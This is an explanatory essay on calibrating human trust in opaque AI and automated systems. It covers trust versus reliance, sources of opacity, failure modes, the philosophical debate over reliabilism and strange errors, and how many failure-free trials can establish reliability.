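# Calibrating trust in opaque automated systems whose failure modes are unknown

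## What is well-calibrated trust, and what makes a system opaque?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can actually do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers wanted to help operators of industrial equipment decide when to leave a task to a controller and when to take it back. Benk and Sokol (2026) describe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* how researchers have since applied the idea to medical diagnosis, law enforcement, investment and, most recently, large language models, the systems behind AI assistants. Many of these newer systems are opaque, meaning that the people who depend on them cannot follow how they get from an input to an output. Opacity makes calibration harder because people who cannot see how a system works have little basis for predicting where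 it will fail.

Take an assistant that answers 95% of requests correctly. That figure is an average over two kinds of request. On routine requests the assistant is right 99% of the time. On a rare kind, which looks just like the routine kind to the user, it is right 60% of the time. For the average to come out at 95%, the rare kind must make up about a tenth of the total, so a thousand requests divide roughly like this:

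| Kind of request | Requests | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 897 | 9 |
| Rare | 103 | 41 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 |

A user who expects 95% success is right about the average, but four points too wary on the routine requests and thirty-five points too confident on the rare ones. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals a mistake, and that a missed mistake wastes ten minutes. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss on an unchecked answer is half a minute, so the user sensibly checks nothing and loses about 500 minutes over the thousand requests. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would check only the rare ones and lose about 190 minutes (103 on checks, 90 on the routine mistakes). The user can't recover the difference by adjusting a single level of trust, because more suspicion would lead them to check everything, which would take 1,000 minutes.

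### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance, though the two are nearly the same in ordinary speech. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or sending the drafted letter. They connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

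Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer reliance from a trust questionnaire, or trust from a count of accepted answers. A high count does not show good judgment either, because a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well on average by merely complying. Appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis use the term, requires the person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

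Some philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance, and others disagree. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes the dispute and finds it unclear what "trusting" an AI system is supposed to add to relying on it. Lee and See's definition does not depend on how the dispute is settled. It requires an expectation, some uncertainty and something to lose, but the machine does not need to have motives. Lee and See grant that automation has no intentions except those its designers built into it.

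### When trust is appropriate

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. They add two measures to calibration, and the 95% example shows why calibration alone is not enough.

Resolution is the precision with which trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a user's confidence rises only from 94% to 96% while the assistant's success rate ranges from 60% to 99%, resolution is poor because large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A user with high functional specificity might trust the assistant's arithmetic and doubt its citations. Temporal specificity is the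 degree to which trust changes as capability changes, including when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. If the rare requests in the example grow from a tenth of the total to half, overall success falls to just under 80% even though the assistant has not changed, but a user with low temporal specificity still expects 95%.

Someone who holds exactly 95% trust in the assistant therefore has good calibration at the level of the whole system, but no resolution or functional specificity. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly argues that AI explanations should be designed to help users recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adapt accordingly, which shifting their average trust does not achieve. Much research still asks people for one global rating, which cannot show whether their trust varies with the system's reliability.

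Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for the behaviour that follows from misplaced trust, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation. It includes failures of monitoring and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of false alarms. A related tendency is algorithm aversion, the readiness to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A person using the 95% assistant can make both mistakes in one morning, by passing on a wrong answer to a rare request and then redoing a right answer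 to a routine one.

Parasuraman and Riley use a further category, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work alongside the automation. Bad reliance therefore need not start with the user.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past operation, reliability and predictability. Process is how it operates, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These categories come from research on trust between people, where the corresponding qualities are ability, integrity and benevolence.

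Each kind of information supports inferences about the others. For example, a driver who knows that a route planner computes the shortest path on a map from last spring can tell, before it makes any mistakes, that it will not account for a road that opened in the summer. A hundred successful trips on older roads would not have revealed this. Someone who knows a system's process can therefore identify conditions in which it will fail before any such failure appears in its record of performance.

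Lee and See report that trust can be quite robust when it rests on several grounds but tends to be fragile when it rests on only one. They draw on work by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close personal relationships, according to which trust based on understanding a partner's motives survives better than trust based only on the partner's reliable conduct. This finding may not fully apply to machines, which have no motives to understand. Relying on several grounds still seems sounder, because a person with only one source of evidence has nothing to fall back on when that source yields something unexpected.

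Opacity hides most of the information about process. Some information about purpose remains, because a developer can still state what a system is for, but for a general assistant that statement rules out few uses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models lack a defined operational envelope, a description of the conditions under which the system should behave properly. Engineers of automated cars write such descriptions, and Khlaaf proposes that AI developers do the same. Without one, a user cannot tell whether the designers intended the system to handle a given request. Because the process is hidden, the user also cannot check whether the system serves its stated purpose. That leaves only performance, which the user in the example sees as a single number.

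### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, as summarised in *Data over dialogue* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is intentional concealment, since a company may keep its system secret. The second is technical illiteracy, since a user may lack the training to understand a system that is open to inspection. The third, which Burrell calls cognitive mismatch, arises because machine learning adjusts a very large number of quantities at once, and human reasoning does not work on that scale or in those terms.

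*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Burrell separates these because each needs its own remedy. Disclosure can lift secrecy, and education or a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither does much about cognitive mismatch. Even developers who own the code and have all the relevant expertise cannot follow the computation in a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training. Wood and Rebera give one reason in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is that there are too many weights and connections for anyone to go through, and developers may retrain the system within weeks or months, before a full review of the old version could finish.

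The training process can also be opaque. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of which real-world patterns a network's prediction function encodes, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how its weights developed during training. Designers may still not understand the training process despite having full access to it. Stein and Raidl attribute this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update affects the next, and the whole process depends on the training data. Because these features are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. This makes trust harder to calibrate, since a developer who cannot explain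 how training shaped the system is poorly placed to identify the gaps it left.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys offers a more exact definition, which Durán and Formanek (2018) quote and refine in *Grounds for trust*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which Durán and Formanek read as the steps that justify the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. On this account, opacity depends on the person and the time as well as the process, so the same program may be transparent to its author and opaque to everyone else. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds the practical condition that the decision-maker must be able to survey the steps in a timely manner. Under that condition, a process is still opaque for the purpose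 of making a decision if the explanation arrives a month afterwards.

Durán and Formanek also split "knowing the steps" into access and surveyability. A person may be unable to get the steps, or may have all of them but be unable to check them in the time available. This distinction helps explain Wood and Rebera's claim that large language models are opaque "in principle" as well as in practice. Anyone who has a model's weights can recompute each multiplication, so access may be complete, but no human can survey the result as a line of justification.

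Julian Newman has argued that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, and that well-architected software is not opaque because its modular structure lets people find and correct errors. That may hold for programs designed module by module, but it offers little help with a network whose working parts emerged from training. Durán and Formanek concede that most computational processes in science are essentially opaque to humans, but argue that scientists may still justifiably believe the results of a simulation if the process is reliable. Scientists can establish reliability from outside, through verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes justified trust in an opaque system depend heavily on evidence about when the system succeeds and fails, and some forms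 of that evidence are much more useful than others.

### Failure rates, failure modes and unknown failure modes

Engineers distinguish a failure, in which a system does not perform its function within specified limits, from a failure mode, which is the form the failure takes. For questions of trust, the description of a failure mode should include the conditions that bring the failure on. Khlaaf stresses that hardware and software fail differently. Hardware parts fail at random, for instance from radiation, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. A failure rate alone describes random hardware failures much better than systematic software failures. The assistant's fifty errors in a thousand look randomly scattered to a user who sees only the total, but four out of five of them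 occur in one place.

A user who knows the failure *rate*, 5%, can allow for mistakes or decide that the task is too important to delegate, but the rate doesn't show them which answers to check. If the user then learns that the rare requests are those whose answer depends on a recently changed rule, they know a failure *mode*. They can send such requests elsewhere even without knowing exactly how often the assistant gets them wrong. When a failure mode is *unknown*, nobody has recognised the pattern yet, so a precaution could work against it only by accident.

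Decision theorists draw a similar distinction between risk, ambiguity and strict uncertainty, which Benk and Sokol apply to AI advice. Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown but could be found out. Under strict uncertainty, the person does not know the possible outcomes and cannot find them out. A known failure rate resembles risk, a known failure mode of unmeasured frequency resembles ambiguity, and an unknown failure mode comes closest to strict uncertainty. Benk and Sokol conclude that trust calibration suits only well-defined problems, since it requires correct answers, a stable standard and a fixed list of options. This is a good objection for questions that have no ascertainable right answer. It has less force against the assistant, whose success rate on rare requests is 60% whether or not anyone has measured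 it, so a correct level of trust exists and the user's difficulty is finding it.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn the unknown part into a quantity of its own. After *t* test outputs, they define

*R*ₜ = P(the next output contains a failure of a kind not yet seen | the first *t* outputs).

One test of whether a failure counts as "not yet seen" is whether the developer's existing fixes would deal with it. A system can have a lower failure rate than another but a higher *R*ₜ. For example, one system may fail on 5% of tasks, always in ways that its developers have catalogued, so that *R*ₜ is close to zero. Another may fail on only 1% but be harder to prepare for, because nearly every failure is new.

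Wood and Rebera give an example of how such a gap can matter in use. An opaque image-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human operator must decide what happens next, they can look at the footage, see that the person has no weapon, and take no further action. If the same system directs an autonomous weapon, no one makes that check. The users may be unable to compensate by limiting where and when the weapon operates, because they may not know what mistakes could occur, or why.

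## Why does a colleague's track record tell us more than a machine's?

People cope with unknown failure modes in one another all the time. When a firm hires a bookkeeper, nobody knows every way she might go wrong, yet after watching her for a few weeks, her colleagues may let her run the payroll. This small sample is enough because they already know a great deal about people, which lets them infer how she will act in situations they haven't seen. Much of that knowledge does not hold for an opaque system.

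### What a few weeks with a colleague can show

Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can reconcile a year of foreign-currency accounts can almost certainly add up an expense claim. Suppose a firm's work comes in ten grades of difficulty, and anyone who can do one grade can do all the easier ones. The firm can then infer from a single success at grade eight that the person can also do the seven easier grades. If ability at each grade were unrelated to ability at the others, the firm could infer nothing about the other grades from that success and would have to test all ten. People are much closer to the first case, though they don't fit it perfectly.

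An opaque system's abilities may also be correlated, but in ways people would not guess. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. It could succeed on a dim, cluttered photograph that includes a spoon and fail on a clear one that doesn't, so we could not infer from its success on the hard picture that it would succeed on the easy one.

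We also know from our own mistakes which ones to expect from a colleague. Bookkeepers transpose digits and copy last year's rate, and their colleagues know to look for this because they have done it themselves. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that such knowledge is so widely shared that we can usually leave it unstated when we judge a human expert. They borrow a thought experiment from Paul Humphreys about a man called Roger, who recognises photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. One answer like that would make us doubt all his others, although it would hardly change his success rate.

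Neural networks make mistakes like Roger's. Researchers once altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Unaltered photographs can have the same effect, and researchers have collected examples in a dataset called ImageNet-A. A language model trained on human writing may share more of our mistakes than an image classifier does, but its users do not know how many more.

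A colleague who is unsure usually hesitates or asks someone, which makes the answers she gives without hesitation more credible. Opaque systems appear to signal doubt too, since a classifier attaches a probability to each label and an assistant can write that it is not certain. These signals are useful only if the expressed confidence is lower when the answers are wrong, and in the panda case it was not.

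Colleagues can also explain themselves, either by showing what supports a result or by describing how they reached it. The bookkeeper can point to the invoices behind a figure, which support it however she arrived at it. An opaque system can sometimes provide such support too. A proof that passes a computer check is sound however the system found it, and Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees no problem with scientists using an opaque system to suggest hypotheses that they then justify by other means. The bookkeeper can also describe how she reached the figure. An opaque system may only appear to do this because, as Koskinen notes, an explanation constructed afterwards may not match the process that produced the output.

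People learn from their errors, so a bookkeeper who is told about a mistake is less likely to repeat it next month. Shen treats a trained model as a fixed function with no memory, which gives the same output for the same input. An assistant may appear to learn when it apologises and corrects its answer, but it can repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless its developers retrain it or a stored note carries the correction over.

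The bookkeeper must also answer for her errors. She could lose her job and her reputation, so she has reason to take care over entries that nobody checks, which makes the checked entries a fairer sample of the rest. The system has nothing to lose, and although its developer does, no employee of the developer takes care over each answer.

Finally, a bookkeeper's good work in March is evidence about her work in June because she is still the same person. A machine can be even more consistent. Shen observes that anyone who controls a model's inputs, including its random numbers, can rerun it on the same data and get an identical result. Nobody can return a bookkeeper to an earlier state. But this consistency helps only those who control which version they are running. If a provider replaces the model but keeps the product's name, the old record describes a different system.

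### Other people are opaque too

One objection is that we cannot observe a colleague's reasoning either. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in the United States to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had reached that result. Yet judges routinely assess defendants without explaining how they do it. Doctors likewise adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using judgment they often cannot explain, and another doctor with the same facts might judge differently.

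Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, use the Loomis case to introduce a series of experiments on whether people really understand human decisions better. They took their method from research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to think one understands how something works until one has to explain it. In three experiments, with about 400 online participants each, they asked about a judge assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist reading MRI scans. Half the participants in each experiment considered an algorithm doing the same job. Some rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and others first had to explain in detail how the person or algorithm reached a decision. The average ratings were:

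| Decision | Human, rated straight away | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Before explaining, participants rated their understanding of the human 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Most of this apparent advantage disappeared among those who had tried to explain, whose ratings differed by 0.2 points for the judge, 0.3 for the radiologist and 0.8 for the recruiter.

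Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion to projection. People assume that another person decides in much the same way as they think they would. To test this, the researchers told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. They then measured how far participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to give an explanation. Among participants told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was hard, ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's understanding of their own judgment also correlated more strongly with their claimed understanding of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48), though the second correlation suggests that they project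 onto algorithms too.

Another experiment changed how similar participants felt to the decision-maker. When participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist, the fall in their ratings of the radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. The same exercise made no significant difference for the algorithm.

These results are good evidence that people overrate their insight into how others decide, but they do not show that a colleague's record and a machine's record deserve equal weight. Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a decision, and did not ask anyone to predict which cases a judge or an algorithm would get wrong. A patient may have no idea how a radiologist reads a scan and still be right to expect that she will do worse when tired and that she will not mistake a knee for an unrelated object. Projection misleads people about the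 details of another person's reasoning, but it can still give them a fair idea of that person's likely mistakes, because the two people really are alike. The participants were also judging strangers in specialist jobs, whereas colleagues have weeks of observation to correct their first impressions.

So the contrast between colleagues and machines still holds, but it is narrower. Colleagues' accounts of their own thinking deserve less credit than we tend to give them. But whether or not we can see how colleagues think, their abilities come in a predictable order, their errors are familiar, and they have to answer for those errors.

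Institutions have also had a long time to adapt to human opacity. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more transparency from automated decisions than human decision-makers could provide. Koskinen replies that this does not hold in science, where nobody accepts a claim merely because a trusted colleague arrived at it. Researchers must offer grounds that others can examine, and they have procedures for catching the errors that people typically make. Historians, for example, know how memory fails, so they do not take recollections at face value.

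### Reliability without understanding

Philosophers disagree about how much all this matters if the machine has a better record than the colleague. Durán and Formanek defend opaque but reliable simulations, a position they call computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

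Goldman does not require the believer to show that the process behind a belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek require something similar to this of scientists, who need not follow a simulation's steps but must have reasons to think their methods for testing it are reliable. One such method is to compare models built on different principles. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of regional populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional model put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher, a difference the researchers could trace to its simpler assumptions about who meets whom. The agreement gives some reason to believe the timing even if nobody can follow either computation. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable methods ends.

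Doctors have sometimes been right to rely on treatments they did not understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Theory has sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. If an opaque diagnostic system is more accurate in tests than one that doctors can interpret, more patients may die if doctors choose the interpretable one. This argument is strong for a system with one well-defined task but weaker for a general assistant, because a drug has a fixed composition and a list of conditions it is meant to treat, and the assistant may have neither.

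Shen goes further and argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating whether to trust it. He first requires the user to specify what they are trusting the model to do, which he calls a trust contract. Trustworthiness is then the user's estimate of

P(*S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B*),

where *f* is the model, *T* is the set of tasks, *D* is the distribution of data on which it will perform them, and *S* equals 1 if the model meets the user's standard and 0 if it does not. *B* is the available evidence about the model's behaviour. Someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect evidence about all of these, so they do not need to see inside it. Nor is seeing inside enough for complex programs, some of which nobody can predict without running them.

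Shen weakens the claim of necessity by allowing that inspection alone may suffice when both the model and the contract are simple. He also says the claim of sufficiency holds only in principle. A tester who can run any test may still not know which ones to run, and one who never thinks of spoons may never discover that the sauce classifier depends on them.

Even reliabilists deny that a high success rate is enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The network scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference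 between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the result would justify believing someone is a criminal because of their face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account.

Durán therefore understands reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which requires more than a good record so far. Evidence for it includes the system's technical performance, its fit with established science, and whether it withstands criticism from other researchers. Even then, a system may be reliable only locally. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which produced accurate recommendations for cancer patients in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

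### Errors that nobody expects

Rathkopf and Heinrichs think reliabilism leaves out something more basic. They imagine an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system that judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and the system in 990. If justification depends only on these counts, we should believe the system.

The counts support the system less strongly than they seem to, even if we ignore what kinds of errors each makes. Suppose the oncologist and the system err independently. In 1,000 cases, the system will be right and the oncologist wrong about 50 times, and the reverse will happen about 10 times. When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 84% of the time, not 99%. That is still a good reason to prefer its answer if all errors are equally bad.

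The errors may not be equally harmful. If each of the oncologist's 50 errors does one unit of harm and each of the system's 10 does eight, the system does more harm in total (80 units against 50) despite making fewer errors. A reliabilist can deal with this by recording how bad each error was and comparing the totals. That works for errors that have already occurred, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs are most concerned about those that have not. They define a *strange error* as one that results from a change in the input that people either overlook or consider irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. For example, a system might diagnose meningitis in someone with a brain tumour because of an inscrutable pattern in the scan. Because people do not notice the trigger, they cannot tell when such an error is likely. They also cannot guess what it will look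 like, because the system may not judge similarity as people do.

Humphreys has suggested accepting a model as reliable only if none of its outputs is further from the truth than some threshold δ, with distance based on what the relevant experts consider similar. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that testers can only ever say they have not *yet* observed an output beyond δ. They add that the rule might lead people to reject a very accurate model with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one with ordinary errors, which could be the worse choice in medicine. With this second objection they concede a good deal to the reliabilists, since it means that strangeness is one drawback among others and sometimes worth accepting. The examples also come mostly from older image classifiers, so how often current systems make strange errors is a separate empirical question.

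### Trust, reliance and who answers

Some of the dispute is about the word "trust". Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the philosophical positions and analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A patient relies on a doctor's training but also expects the doctor to act in the patient's interest, and may feel betrayed if the doctor does not. A driver whose car fails to start is only disappointed. This view seems to imply that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Other philosophers use looser definitions, with some taking trust in AI to be reliance without monitoring and others taking it to be trust in the people who design the system.

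Koskinen thinks the difference between trust and reliance matters because of how scientists depend on one another. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do, so each must trust the others to be honest and careful. Scientists also use instruments they do not understand, which Koskinen thinks is acceptable as long as someone does understand the instrument and can answer for it. She argues that nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it. She agrees that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they do not distinguish trust from reliance and say nothing about who is responsible.

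In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) also argues that trust requires transparency. But he thinks improving the trustworthiness of the whole socio-technical system in which AI operates is more fruitful than trying to open the black box.

Reliabilists can reply that science may not need trust of this kind at every point. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a response to Koskinen, argues that scientists can rely on some opaque systems without it, for example AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) thinks that demanding full transparency may be unusually strict, since some uncertainty about conclusions remains even when people do all the research. Koskinen denies that developers can be responsible for processing they cannot follow and that explanation tools can supply public reasons for a system's outputs, but Peters thinks both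 are possible.

Peters seems to have the better case on responsibility. A drug company can answer for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows because its trials and the side-effect reports it collects give it a record of how the drug performs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs take a similar view of AI developers. In their view, nobody is to blame for failing to foresee a particular strange error, but developers are partly to blame for ordinary errors they missed because they tested carelessly. Where no one is at fault, Rathkopf and Heinrichs want schemes that compensate people for harm without first finding someone to blame.

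Both sides therefore need a record of performance, which may not exist. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgment a rather weak source of reliability for most simulations, but acknowledge that climate scientists must rely on it because they have too little data to validate their simulations thoroughly. Shen says that users who have no data from the intended setting must infer a model's behaviour from substitute tasks. The critics also need observed errors, because nobody can study what a system's errors are like without seeing some.

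A hospital that runs a fixed version of a diagnostic system on thousands of its own past scans can build a track record for that system. Someone who occasionally asks an online assistant a question usually cannot, because they see few of its answers, often do not learn which were wrong, and may not know when the provider has changed the model. Even if a system only has to be reliable for people to be justified in relying on it, this person does not yet have evidence that the assistant is reliable.

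## How many successes would show that a system is reliable?

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant real questions, checks each answer and finds no mistakes. How reliable this shows the assistant to be depends partly on how many answers they checked and partly on assumptions that fit simple machinery better than they fit AI.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

If a system fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks, the probability that it succeeds *n* times in a row is

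(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so a long clean run lets us rule out high failure rates. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with confidence *C*, we need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 4.605 / 0.0010005, or about 4,600, tasks without a failure. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives a quick estimate. If *n* tasks produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

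| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed at 95% | Clean tasks needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The confidence level describes the testing method. If the system's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 1% of runs of the 4,603-task test would have no failures.

Each failure means the tester needs more tasks to show the same reliability. One failure in 3,000 tasks raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the tester would need about 4,740 tasks in total to bring it back down. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a way of testing AI agents, gives an example with 50 trials and a required success rate of 85%. The agent failed some of the trials, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 78.9%, so the verdict was "inconclusive".

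The formula also holds only if the tester chose the length of the run in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 200 successes in a row from almost any system. A system that fails on 1 task in 50 produces such a run after about 2,800 tasks on average. Restarting is fair only if someone has removed the cause of the failure without adding a new fault, and showing that takes another long run.

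Li, Hays and colleagues designed their method for estimating *R*ₜ, the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, with this problem in mind. Their upper bound remains valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop. They tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. If the agents had never failed, 29 sessions would have been enough by the simple formula, but new kinds of failure kept turning up.

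### What the prior contributes

A confidence level is not the probability that the system is reliable. To calculate that probability, we need a prior, which is how likely we thought each failure rate was before the test.

Suppose an assistant fails on either 1 task in 50 or 1 in 10,000. A user who thinks these rates equally likely and then sees it complete 200 tasks without failing should put the chance of the worse rate at about 2%. A user who started out 95% sure of the worse rate should still put it at 25%. If the worse rate were 1 in 1,000, the first user's estimate would fall only from 50% to 46%, because a system that fails so rarely will usually complete 200 tasks without failing. A few hundred successes can therefore distinguish a system that fails often from one that rarely fails, but they provide little evidence about how rare the failures are.

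Someone with no idea of the failure rate might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes, the probability that the next *m* tasks will all succeed is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 200 successes, the next task has a 99.5% chance of succeeding, but the chance that the next 200 will all succeed is only 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for software that runs continuously. They described the prior with two numbers, *a* and *b*, and showed that a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will survive a further time *t* with probability

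((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

If all failure rates seem equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing in the next thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since developers usually know something about their software. So they also asked what a tester would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long. The test raises the chance only to 50%, so nearly all the tester's confidence comes from the prior.

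Even a strong prior may be less useful than it sounds. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000 may feel safe in using a figure of 1 in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, showed that this does not follow. If *x* is the expert's doubt and *y* is the claimed failure rate, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as

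*x* + *y* − *xy*,

because the expert has not ruled out that the system always fails if the claim is false. Here that comes to just over 1 in 100, ten times worse than the supposedly safe figure. Testing helps a good deal in this case, since a system that always failed would do so on the first demand.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Some systems need to fail far less often than once in 1,000 tasks. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of critical equipment on airliners to occur less than once in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

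In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers would have to wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if its failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower. By the rule of three, establishing even a rate of 10⁻⁷ would take about 3,400 years of operation without a failure.

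Fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, testers had run the program for 22 times its mean time to failure when that mean was 289 units of time, and for 70 times the mean when it reached 1,054 units. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

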